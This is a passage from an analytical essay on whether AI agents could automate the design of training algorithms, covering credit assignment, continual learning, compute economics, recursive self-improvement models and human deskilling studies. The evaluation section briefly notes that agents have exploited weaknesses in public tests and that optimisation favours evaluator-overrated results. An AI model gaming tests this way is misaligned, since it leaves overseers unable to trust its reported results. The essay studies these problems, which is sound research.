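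Zhang proves that a log, however long, can leave it unclear even whether an action helped or hurt. In a simple version, some of a company's chips are faulty on half of all days, and the log doesn't mention this. An agent starts training gently on the faulty days and at full speed on the others, and every run succeeds. The log fits two explanations equally well. The gentle start may have rescued the runs on faulty days and would have done no harm on good ones, or it may have been unnecessary on faulty days and would have ruined the runs on good ones.

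The solution is to return to the same state, take a different action and compare the results. This is quick for a mathematics problem, but repeating a three-week project from day four takes another 17 days. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes one newer alternative, in which the model periodically summarises its work and cites the turns it considers important. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts and strengthens the signal for those turns. The method beat other kinds of reinforcement learning on search and research questions. However, the model must already be able to tell, to some extent, what mattered, and a beginner in a new field lacks that ability. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives web navigation and multi-step travel planning as examples of long tasks, but both are far shorter than a research project.

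To test a method properly, researchers could use it to estimate which decisions helped in finished projects that lasted several weeks, and by how much. They would then rerun a sample of the projects from the points where those decisions were made, choosing differently. The method works if its estimates match the measured differences in results.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means keeping what was learned on one task and using it in later ones without losing older abilities. A person who spends a month on sparse attention starts the next project knowing more, but a language model usually doesn't because its weights stay fixed after release. Without continual learning, an agent has to rediscover on every project what it learned on the last one, and this limits its ability to form ideas more than its other abilities.

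An agent can store what it learns either in the model's weights or in notes, code and records outside the model. Changing the weights can overwrite what they already contain, a problem researchers described in 1989. External records avoid this, but the agent has to find the right one and recognise when it no longer applies.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes per task. In one version, the agents kept their conversation and files from task to task, and in the other they started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through a task, the agents that kept their history led by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, nearly all of it due to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 7.6 points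 higher with its history. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse with their history than without it.

Most of the early advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Qin and colleagues also found agents applying an old lesson where it didn't fit, or replacing a sound solution with one that only suited the visible data. In a separate experiment, the agents received written summaries of earlier work. For two of the models, summaries from unrelated tasks improved the final result about as much as summaries from related tasks.

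Differences in the records and the task may explain why Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found a large benefit from past records. Their records contained the measured results of dozens or hundreds of experiments on very similar questions, while Qin's agents had at most four earlier tasks and wrote their own summaries. Wang's model also only had to rank the options it was given, not build anything with what it had learned. A good store of results may help an agent choose between options before it helps the agent do better work.

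*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer chains of office and technical work, with 120 tasks of five levels each. An agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. But the main test doesn't compare agents with one that forgets everything between levels, so some failures may be due to hard assignments rather than a failure to learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) points out that a stronger model that learns nothing can win such a test unless the tasks share a hidden pattern that only experience reveals.

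Fifty related research projects in a row would be a better test than five short ones. One copy of a system would keep its experience from project to project, and another with the same budget would start fresh each time. The copy that keeps its experience should produce better final results, its lead should grow over the series, and it should still be able to do the earlier projects at the end.

### Sample efficiency

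Sample efficiency is how much a learner learns from each example or trial. It matters most when a problem is new, because there are few past results and new ones are hard to obtain. An agent with poor sample efficiency can tune a familiar method but gets stuck when it has to form and test ideas about an unfamiliar one. Trying thousands of variants on tiny models helps only if the results still hold on large ones, and in the automated searches for update rules they often didn't.

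The way developers now train models makes this worse. In pre-training, a model can learn something from every piece of text. In reinforcement learning, it may write more than 10,000 tokens before getting feedback on whether its answer was right. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Reinforcement learning can still be useful, since one bit about whether a proof works may be worth more than many bits about word order. But the scarcity of information makes it a poor way to learn from projects that take weeks.

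Models seem to learn much more efficiently from examples in their context. In the hardest of Wang and colleagues' settings, reinforcement learning for code, Opus 5's rank correlation on 115 new experiments rose from 0.48 to 0.62 after it saw the results of only 34 others. Two simple statistical methods given the same 34 results did no better than the model had done without them. The model could draw on what it had read about similar systems, as an experienced engineer would, but it would have much less to draw on for a type of training that nobody had written about.

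A better test of whether an agent can design training algorithms would use a kind of model and data with no published literature. Researchers could invent such a problem, then give the agent and a team of engineers 30 experiments each. If the agent's training algorithm was as good as the team's on several such problems, the agent would have met the requirement for algorithm design, regardless of what was in its own training data.

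### Evaluation that stays valid under optimisation

The outer loop keeps whatever scores best, so it favors algorithms that the test overrates, even when no agent cheats. If 100 training algorithms are equally good and the test's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 algorithms, the gap grows to about 3.9 points. An agent that looks for weaknesses in the test, as some agents did in public tests, will distort the scores more than chance does.

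A fresh set of hidden questions fixes the problem when an answer is plainly right or wrong, but much of research can't be checked this way. Nobody can run a program to find out whether an explanation of a failed experiment is correct, whether a model will behave well in situations its testers never imagined, or whether a problem was worth solving. If the evaluation is unreliable, so are the final decision to keep or drop an idea and every ability the agent learned from the evaluation's scores.

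The usual substitute is another model acting as judge. Of 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed methods to cope with steps whose correctness is hard to check. Zhang treats such judges' scores as stand-ins until someone has compared them with the effect of actually changing an action. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) shows that small trained models can predict which idea will win at least as well as the best general models, and proposes using them to reward research agents. Wen and colleagues suggest the same use for their system. But a forecaster that is right 77% of the time on ideas from published papers may do much worse on ideas that an agent has shaped to score well with it, a possibility neither study tested.

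An evaluator would pass if it stayed accurate while agents were trained to score well on it. Researchers could train the agents for longer and longer and send a sample of the top-scoring results to a slow, expensive check, such as having independent experts repeat the work or using the results for a year. The evaluator should agree with this check as often after a million attempts as after a hundred. This is the least developed of the five abilities, and for some questions even the expensive check is uncertain.

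### Does any of this need a new idea?

In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that much of AI research can be automated without a new advance in training. He describes most of the work as a loop in which people take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. They also run many variations of known experiments. Ideas that change the field come only occasionally. His examples are the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Since agents are already good at routine engineering, he thinks they can improve their own successors even if they remain fairly uncreative, though progress would be slower. He also considers it more likely than not that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end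 of 2028.

Clark's evidence shows how fast the routine part is changing. Anthropic gave Claude models the task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Their average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Clark acknowledges that his case is weaker when it comes to radical new ideas, which he doesn't think AI can invent yet. In one project, a Gemini model attempted about 700 open mathematical problems, which led to 13 solutions, and the mathematicians involved considered one of them interesting.

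The argument depends on how much progress comes from the routine work, which may differ greatly from the share of working hours it takes. If 100 small improvements each make training 3% more efficient and one new idea makes it ten times as efficient, the small ones together multiply efficiency by about 19, and the idea brings the total to about 190. Agents that can find only the small improvements can still make a lot of progress, as Clark says. But if each architecture has a limited stock of them, the agents will eventually have to find the next big idea themselves or get it from people.

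Another version of the scaling view relies on giving models more computing power when they are used. In Bansal and colleagues' study, this helped Opus 5.5 predict experiments. But longer thinking can't replace facts that the model doesn't have. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, raising Opus 5's effort from lowest to highest increased its rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

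In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the benefit of 100 times more computing at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He expects such increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. These points can both be true, because falling costs for existing abilities don't show that the same methods will produce the missing ones.

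Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes nearly the opposite view to Clark's. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted a return to an age of research from 2026. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. The large improvement in models since then doesn't show which of them is right, because computing power grew and OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main new ideas.

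Andrej Karpathy was more hopeful but just as critical of current methods. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 interview with Patel, he said the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and called reinforcement learning terrible but better than the alternatives. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a reader's notes on the conversation, quotes his doubt that a single algorithm could learn everything from the internet. He said animals don't work like that either, because evolution acts as their outer loop. This complicates the common claim that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do, since a newborn already benefits from evolution's search. A few months after the interview, Karpathy released autoresearch, which fits his view that the problems are tractable and doesn't contradict his estimate that AGI is a decade away.

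Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called for a different kind of system. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* addresses how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. It proposes models that learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan. The language models in Wang and colleagues' study do something similar for experiments without LeCun's architecture. This weakens the claim that his design is necessary for research judgement, though ranking small changes is a much narrower task than general planning.

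In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that learning from human data is reaching its limits. They want agents to learn mainly from their own long streams of experience, with rewards that come from the world instead of from human opinions. Their plan requires much the same advances, since it needs continual learning and credit assignment over long periods. But they thought existing technology was a strong enough base for the plan, which puts them closer to Clark than their criticism of human data might suggest.

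### Do they have an order?

*Continual Learning Exam* proposes a fixed order for some of these abilities, with each requiring all the earlier ones. An agent first learns by preset rules, then decides for itself what to learn, then adapts to new fields, then designs its own investigations, and finally chooses its own research problems. The AI Scientist didn't strictly follow this order, since it chose its own research problem without learning anything lasting from one project to the next. But it did so poorly enough that people still had to pick out its best work, so an agent may still need the earlier abilities to do the later steps well.

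The five abilities can also partly substitute for one another. An agent with better credit assignment learns more from each project, so it needs fewer of them. An agent with good judgement runs fewer useless experiments, so it doesn't need to be as sample-efficient. A long record of experiments can partly replace continual learning and, in Wang and colleagues' results, also improves judgement. A breakthrough in one ability could therefore make the others less urgent, and different combinations of advances may lead to the same result.

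Partly automated research could produce some of the missing advances. Agents already run many more experiments than people did, and the next model can learn which ideas tend to work from every recorded result, including the failures. Credit assignment and sample efficiency also suit automated search, because researchers can measure both on small problems. It is unknown whether rules like DiscoRL's would work on projects that last weeks.

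Better evaluation is harder to obtain by having agents search for it. An agent can propose a thousand new ways to judge research, but if the existing evaluator chooses among them, the one it picks may have the same faults. Clark gives a related calculation for methods of keeping AI systems aligned with what people want. A method that is 99.9% accurate in one generation is about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500, if nobody corrects the errors. Real errors might be smaller, or later systems might catch them. Until somebody shows that they do, the systems need an outside check, which people currently provide.

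## Could compute limits or mathematical limits keep people necessary?

More research may give AI systems an ability they lack, such as reliable evaluation, but it can't remove physical or mathematical limits. Several arguments for a lasting human role in algorithm design are therefore based on such limits. Many of them don't separate the question of whether a limit slows progress from the question of whether it leaves a task that only people can do.

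If "a human skill" means one that only people have, a limit on research matters only if people can get past it and machines can't. Suppose every test of a new training algorithm takes a month on a company's only computing cluster. A research agent can then test only twelve ideas a year, however good it is, but an engineer can't test any more than that, so the shortage creates no work for people. Now suppose the company has plenty of clusters, and its agents can do everything except choose the problem, which takes an engineer one morning per project. Progress is hardly any slower, but no project can start without a person.

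### Compute and labour in one formula

AI research needs computing power to run experiments and labour to design and interpret them. Economists describe such combinations with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

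F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, every experiment needs fixed amounts of compute and labour, so extra labour without extra compute is useless. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Give both inputs equal weight, fix compute at 1, and let labour rise from 1 to 100 because the company starts many copies of an agent. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

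F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

so 100 times the labour only doubles the output. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

The formula applies equally to human and AI labour. At σ = 0.5, a company that hired 100 times as many engineers would also get only twice the output. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent runaway progress and still leave human engineers without work.

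### Two estimates that conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using more than 1% more compute per employee, then σ is above 1 and compute can easily replace labour. They estimated σ at 2.58.

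A company needs larger experiments as its models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaced compute with the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 100 times the labour, output would rise about 35-fold by the first estimate and not at all by the second.

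The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper relative to wages, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by that cost, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which is what buyers do when they can't manage without it.

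The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant over time, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which fits poorly with the assumption. The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

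A σ just below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but a very high one. With equal weights and σ at 0.89, 100 times the labour raises output about 7-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than about 270-fold. In practice, the important question is whether σ is close to 1 or close to 0.

Agents could also ease the compute shortage without new chips. If a run that uses a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the result of a full-size run, a company can do a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. An agent that was better than people at drawing conclusions from small runs would learn more from the same cluster. But this works only for ideas whose benefits are visible in small runs.

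### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the most valuable ideas in the history of language models may have had benefits that were hard to see in small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured improvements by how much they reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold and attributed a negligible amount of it to changes in how performance improves with scale.

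Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and found far smaller gains. A modern transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time. The advantage grew with scale. To reach a higher level of performance, which takes larger training runs, the transformer needed only 1/29 as much compute as the LSTM.

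They extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching from the LSTM to an early transformer produced a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text added another 3.7-fold. Both gains grow with scale. All the other changes together contributed about 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

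A company limited to small training runs would therefore have gained little from the two changes and might not have noticed how good they were. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute make such improvements harder to discover as well as to use. The automated searches for update rules had a similar problem when they relied on small proxy tasks.

The exact figures are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the key difference in scaling by 25%. However, they didn't test improvements in data, and their study covers only the period before the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

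Cunningham and colleagues accept that past improvements favoured large scale, and show what an extreme case would look like:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

But they also suggest that the pattern may result from what researchers were looking for. Computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that make use of huge runs. If compute stopped growing, people or agents might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. How well that would work is unknown.

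If progress depends on ever larger training runs, a small cluster limits a human team as much as it limits an AI agent. People discovered the transformer while compute was growing quickly, so the discovery doesn't show that they can make such advances without that growth. When fewer experiments are possible, research judgement matters more, because each wrong choice uses a larger share of the available compute. That would help people for as long as their judgement is better than the agents', which depends on ability rather than compute.

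### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether recursive self-improvement makes progress accelerate. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
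- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each index point has to add more than about 15% to research effort.

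Cunningham and colleagues roughly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. If the older model gave no help at all, that is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Self-sustaining feedback would have required 15% per point, or about a ninefold gain overall. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback probably wasn't self-sustaining over that period. They also think the benefit per point has been rising, so the feedback could become self-sustaining soon.

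METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed doesn't contradict this, because the company's spending and computing power were growing too. Salvaggio (2026) also points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

Whether progress accelerates is a separate question from whether it needs people. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that ideas may get harder to find as fast as the machines improve. In that case, agents could do all the research while progress stayed steady or slowed. Progress could also accelerate rapidly while people remained necessary for a small part of the work.

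### One step that people must do

Suppose a project takes 100 days. For 10 of those days, an engineer decides what to study and whether to continue, and nothing else can happen until the decision is made. If h is the human share of the original work and machines make everything else s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If h is 0.1, making the rest of the work 10 times as fast shortens the project from 100 days to 19, a speed-up of 5.3. Making it 100 times as fast shortens the project to 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Even if machines did that work instantly, the engineer's 10 days would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 10.

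Research that moved ten times as fast would transform the field, but designing algorithms would still be a skill that only people have. The engineer's share of the project's time would rise from 10% to 92% in the 10.9-day version. If the engineer learned to decide in one day instead of ten, the cap on the speedup would rise to 100-fold, and the skill would be just as necessary.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, generalises this to research made up of many tasks, of which machines can do a share α. Even with unlimited compute, research output can't exceed

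L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ now measures how well one research task can make up for another. If people must do 10% of the tasks and σ is 0, the limit is 10 times what the researchers could do alone, as in the 100-day project. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times, because a great deal of extra work on the automated tasks can partly compensate for scarce human work. A company might, for example, make up for a hasty choice of problem by exploring several problems at once.

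Tadepalli's model shows that progress can accelerate without limit even if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. This happens if the share shrinks fast enough and machines become efficient enough at the tasks they have taken over. In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The model also assumes a permanent human share, so it isn't evidence that people will always be needed.

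### People on tasks that machines can do

A shortage of compute can also leave people doing tasks that machines are able to do, because AI agents need compute to run. For example, a company might have 100 researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 300. If machines can do 60% of the tasks, the researchers concentrate on the other 40%. If machines can do 90%, there is too little compute for all of those tasks, and in Tadepalli's model the company gets more done by moving some researchers back to them. This happens once machines can do more than 75% of the tasks, because compute supplies 300/400 of the company's total labor.

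This supports the claim that algorithm design goes better with people involved, but not the claim that only people can do it, and the support weakens as compute grows. The 100 researchers add a third to what the machines produce alone. If the company's compute could do the work of 100,000 researchers, the same 100 people would add 0.1%. A fair test also has to count their wages, which the company could have spent on more compute.

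People may currently contribute something that extra compute doesn't provide. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study from July 2026 in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500 when people did the work, and people's returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did. The figures for the agents come from a single run, and those for people rely on interviews with contributors. Even if the comparison is right, it describes the agents of mid-2026 and doesn't identify a permanent limit.

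### Limits from theory

Some arguments that people will remain necessary are mathematical and don't depend on the price of chips. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, are about performance averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a model knows whether a courier was late each day from Monday to Thursday and must predict Friday. If "late" and "on time" are equally likely on Friday whatever happened before, every method is right half the time, including one that ignores the data. The theorems extend this to learning and search in general. An algorithm that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others, so no training algorithm is best for everything.

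The theorems rule out a universal best algorithm, but they give people no advantage over machines in finding a suitable one for each problem. An engineer's choices are subject to the same theorems, and averaged over all possible problems, they would be no better than random ones. Engineers succeed because real problems have regularities, such as longer trips taking more time, and because they have learned which algorithms suit which regularities. A machine can learn this too, from many tasks or from records of past experiments.

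Undecidability is another kind of limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checking program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. For the same reason, no checker can determine, for every possible training program, whether it will ever produce an accurate model.

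Port, in *Harvardi Ülikool paneb tehisaru iseseisvalt roboteid ehitama*, an Estonian technology commentary, applies Turing's result to human onlookers too, though strictly the proof is about mechanical procedures. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical understanding goes beyond any such procedure, but many logicians and philosophers reject his argument. Even if Penrose is right, engineers don't appear to use this ability when they design training algorithms. They run the program for a limited time and check the result, which a research agent can also do. Whether a program reaches 90% accuracy within a million steps is decidable, because anyone with enough compute can run it for that many steps and check.

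The third argument is that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data would take too long. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that large cases can't be solved in a practical amount of time. For example, if each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, a computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs about 37 years for 60 choices and about 40 trillion years for 100.

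Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how inputs and correct outputs are distributed in the data. The assumption matters because the difficulty of learning depends on how regular the data is. Three trips were enough to train the courier firm's model because the delivery times all lay on a straight line. If each distance's delivery time were unrelated to the others, no number of trips would help predict the time for a new distance.

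Guerzhoy sees two further obstacles to repairing the proof. A new version would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern each system tends to find first. A system that tries straight lines early will solve the courier's problem quickly, even if learning arbitrary patterns is infeasible. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which classifies skeptical arguments by the computational limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed.

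A valid proof of this kind would support the case that people will remain necessary more than the other two arguments do. Human intelligence already exists, so if nobody could build its equivalent by machine learning in a reasonable time, people would keep abilities that machines lacked. But people would remain necessary for designing training algorithms only if the work required those abilities. The search that found Lion produced a useful update rule without anything resembling human thought, so a machine that designs excellent training algorithms could also be very unlike a person.

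### Hardware and tests in the real world

In Live Science, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, raised a practical objection to the five-level scale of AI self-improvement. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, he noted that systems have improved themselves through feedback for decades, including in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He thinks it is far harder to create an AI that conducts research independently, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results under real conditions. One experiment he was asked about slightly raised a 30-billion-weight model's benchmark results over four rounds. The researchers who proposed the scale also acknowledge that self-improvement needs substantial computing resources and human oversight.

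The objection is strong against the idea of an AI that needs nothing from people. Port similarly argues that no industrial process turns a string of ones and zeros into a new physical computer, but adds that software could still produce and improve itself. Algorithm design is work on software, and the engineers who do it now don't manufacture chips either.

The economic models include two ways around the hardware problem. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed and finds that better software alone might be enough for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which more capable models earn more money, which pays for more compute. Neither requires an AI system to build a chip factory. The second could still be limited by shortages of power or capital, or by local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of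 2026. Those obstacles would also slow human designers.

Real-world testing is harder to avoid. A simulation may miss an important fault in a training algorithm for surgical robots, and a trial with real tissue can't be sped up. People may have to prepare the trial, watch it and report what went wrong. They would be giving the designer information, like the doctors who tell a design system which heart rhythms are dangerous, rather than designing the algorithm themselves. They would take part in the design only if interpreting the failure required knowing how the algorithm was built, and if no machine could learn to interpret it from the same reports.

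## Would people keep the skill once machines could do the work?

Even if no limit of physics or mathematics makes human algorithm designers necessary, people could keep the skill. On the living-skill reading, it survives as long as some people can still design a training algorithm. Programming, chess and Go are similar cases.

### Programming after the compiler

In the early 1950s, a programmer who wanted to compute y = ax + b usually had to write separate machine instructions to fetch x, multiply it by a, add b and store the result. In 1957, IBM released its Fortran compiler, a program that produced such instructions from a formula. People called this kind of tool "automatic programming", which was fair, since the compiler did what programmers had been doing by hand. But somebody still had to write the formula, and "programming" came to mean that instead. The profession grew from a few thousand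 people to millions, because many more programs were worth writing once each took less work.

Few programmers today could write a large program in machine instructions. The skill survives mainly among specialists who build compilers or speed up heavily used routines, because their work still requires it.

This precedent is encouraging for algorithm designers, but it depends on machines leaving some higher-level work to people. A compiler needs an exact statement of what to calculate and never proposes the next program, so writing more programs required more programmers. If a research agent can turn a vague goal into a finished training algorithm, growing demand for algorithms may be met by running more agents instead of hiring more designers.

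### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people could still improve on an engine's play. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with engines. By the late 2010s, engines had become so strong that a person seemed to add little or nothing. The date is uncertain because establishing it would take long matches between an engine alone and the same engine with a human partner. Top correspondence games, in which players may consult engines, now nearly always end in draws, which could hide a small human contribution.

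In chess, people remained useful for perhaps ten to twenty years after a machine beat the best human player. The period could be longer in algorithm design, because a chess engine gets a clear result from every game and can play millions, while a research project may take weeks and end ambiguously. It could also be shorter, because a company would weigh what people contribute against their wages.

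People still play chess, and in Go there is good evidence that professionals have improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, a Go program stronger than any person simulated 10,000 continuations. The researchers compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's choice.

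By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016. Players also began leaving familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, moves that began a new sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, but afterwards they scored only 0.09 points lower.

Shin and colleagues found that memorising the machine's moves can't explain all of the improvement. The moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though by move 21, 99% of games have entered a sequence never played before. The study has no comparison group of players without access to the new programs, so the link to AI rests on timing. A program also judged the moves, and it may favour a style that players had picked up from similar programs. Still,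 the improvement was abrupt and followed a very long flat period.

Go professionals have a reason to stay good without machines, because they compete against other people under rules that ban machine help, and spectators want to watch that kind of contest. A hospital that buys a model to detect dangerous heart rhythms has no such reason to care whether a person designed the training algorithm. Chess and Go therefore suggest that algorithm design could survive as a hobby or a sport, but they provide little evidence about its future as a paid profession. Algorithm design is also harder to practice than Go. A Go player can study on a laptop, while a hobbyist could design algorithms only for small models, where some of the most important effects of scale don't appear.

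### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

Unlike tournament players, most people who use AI at work have no competition to practice for. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learn when they have an AI assistant. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, both of which the assistant could solve completely, and then took a quiz without AI.

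The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 65% to 67%, depending on which figure in Anthropic's summary of the study one uses. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical programmer with it ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught people how the library worked.

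How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven others asked only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. The experiment also covered only one library for about an hour, with participants who didn't need it for their jobs, so it didn't directly test a skill that takes years to build.

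Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. But in a set of trials with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work, as Shen and Tamkin also found.

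Experts may also lose a skill they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from before the software was introduced with 648 later ones in which it was switched off. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

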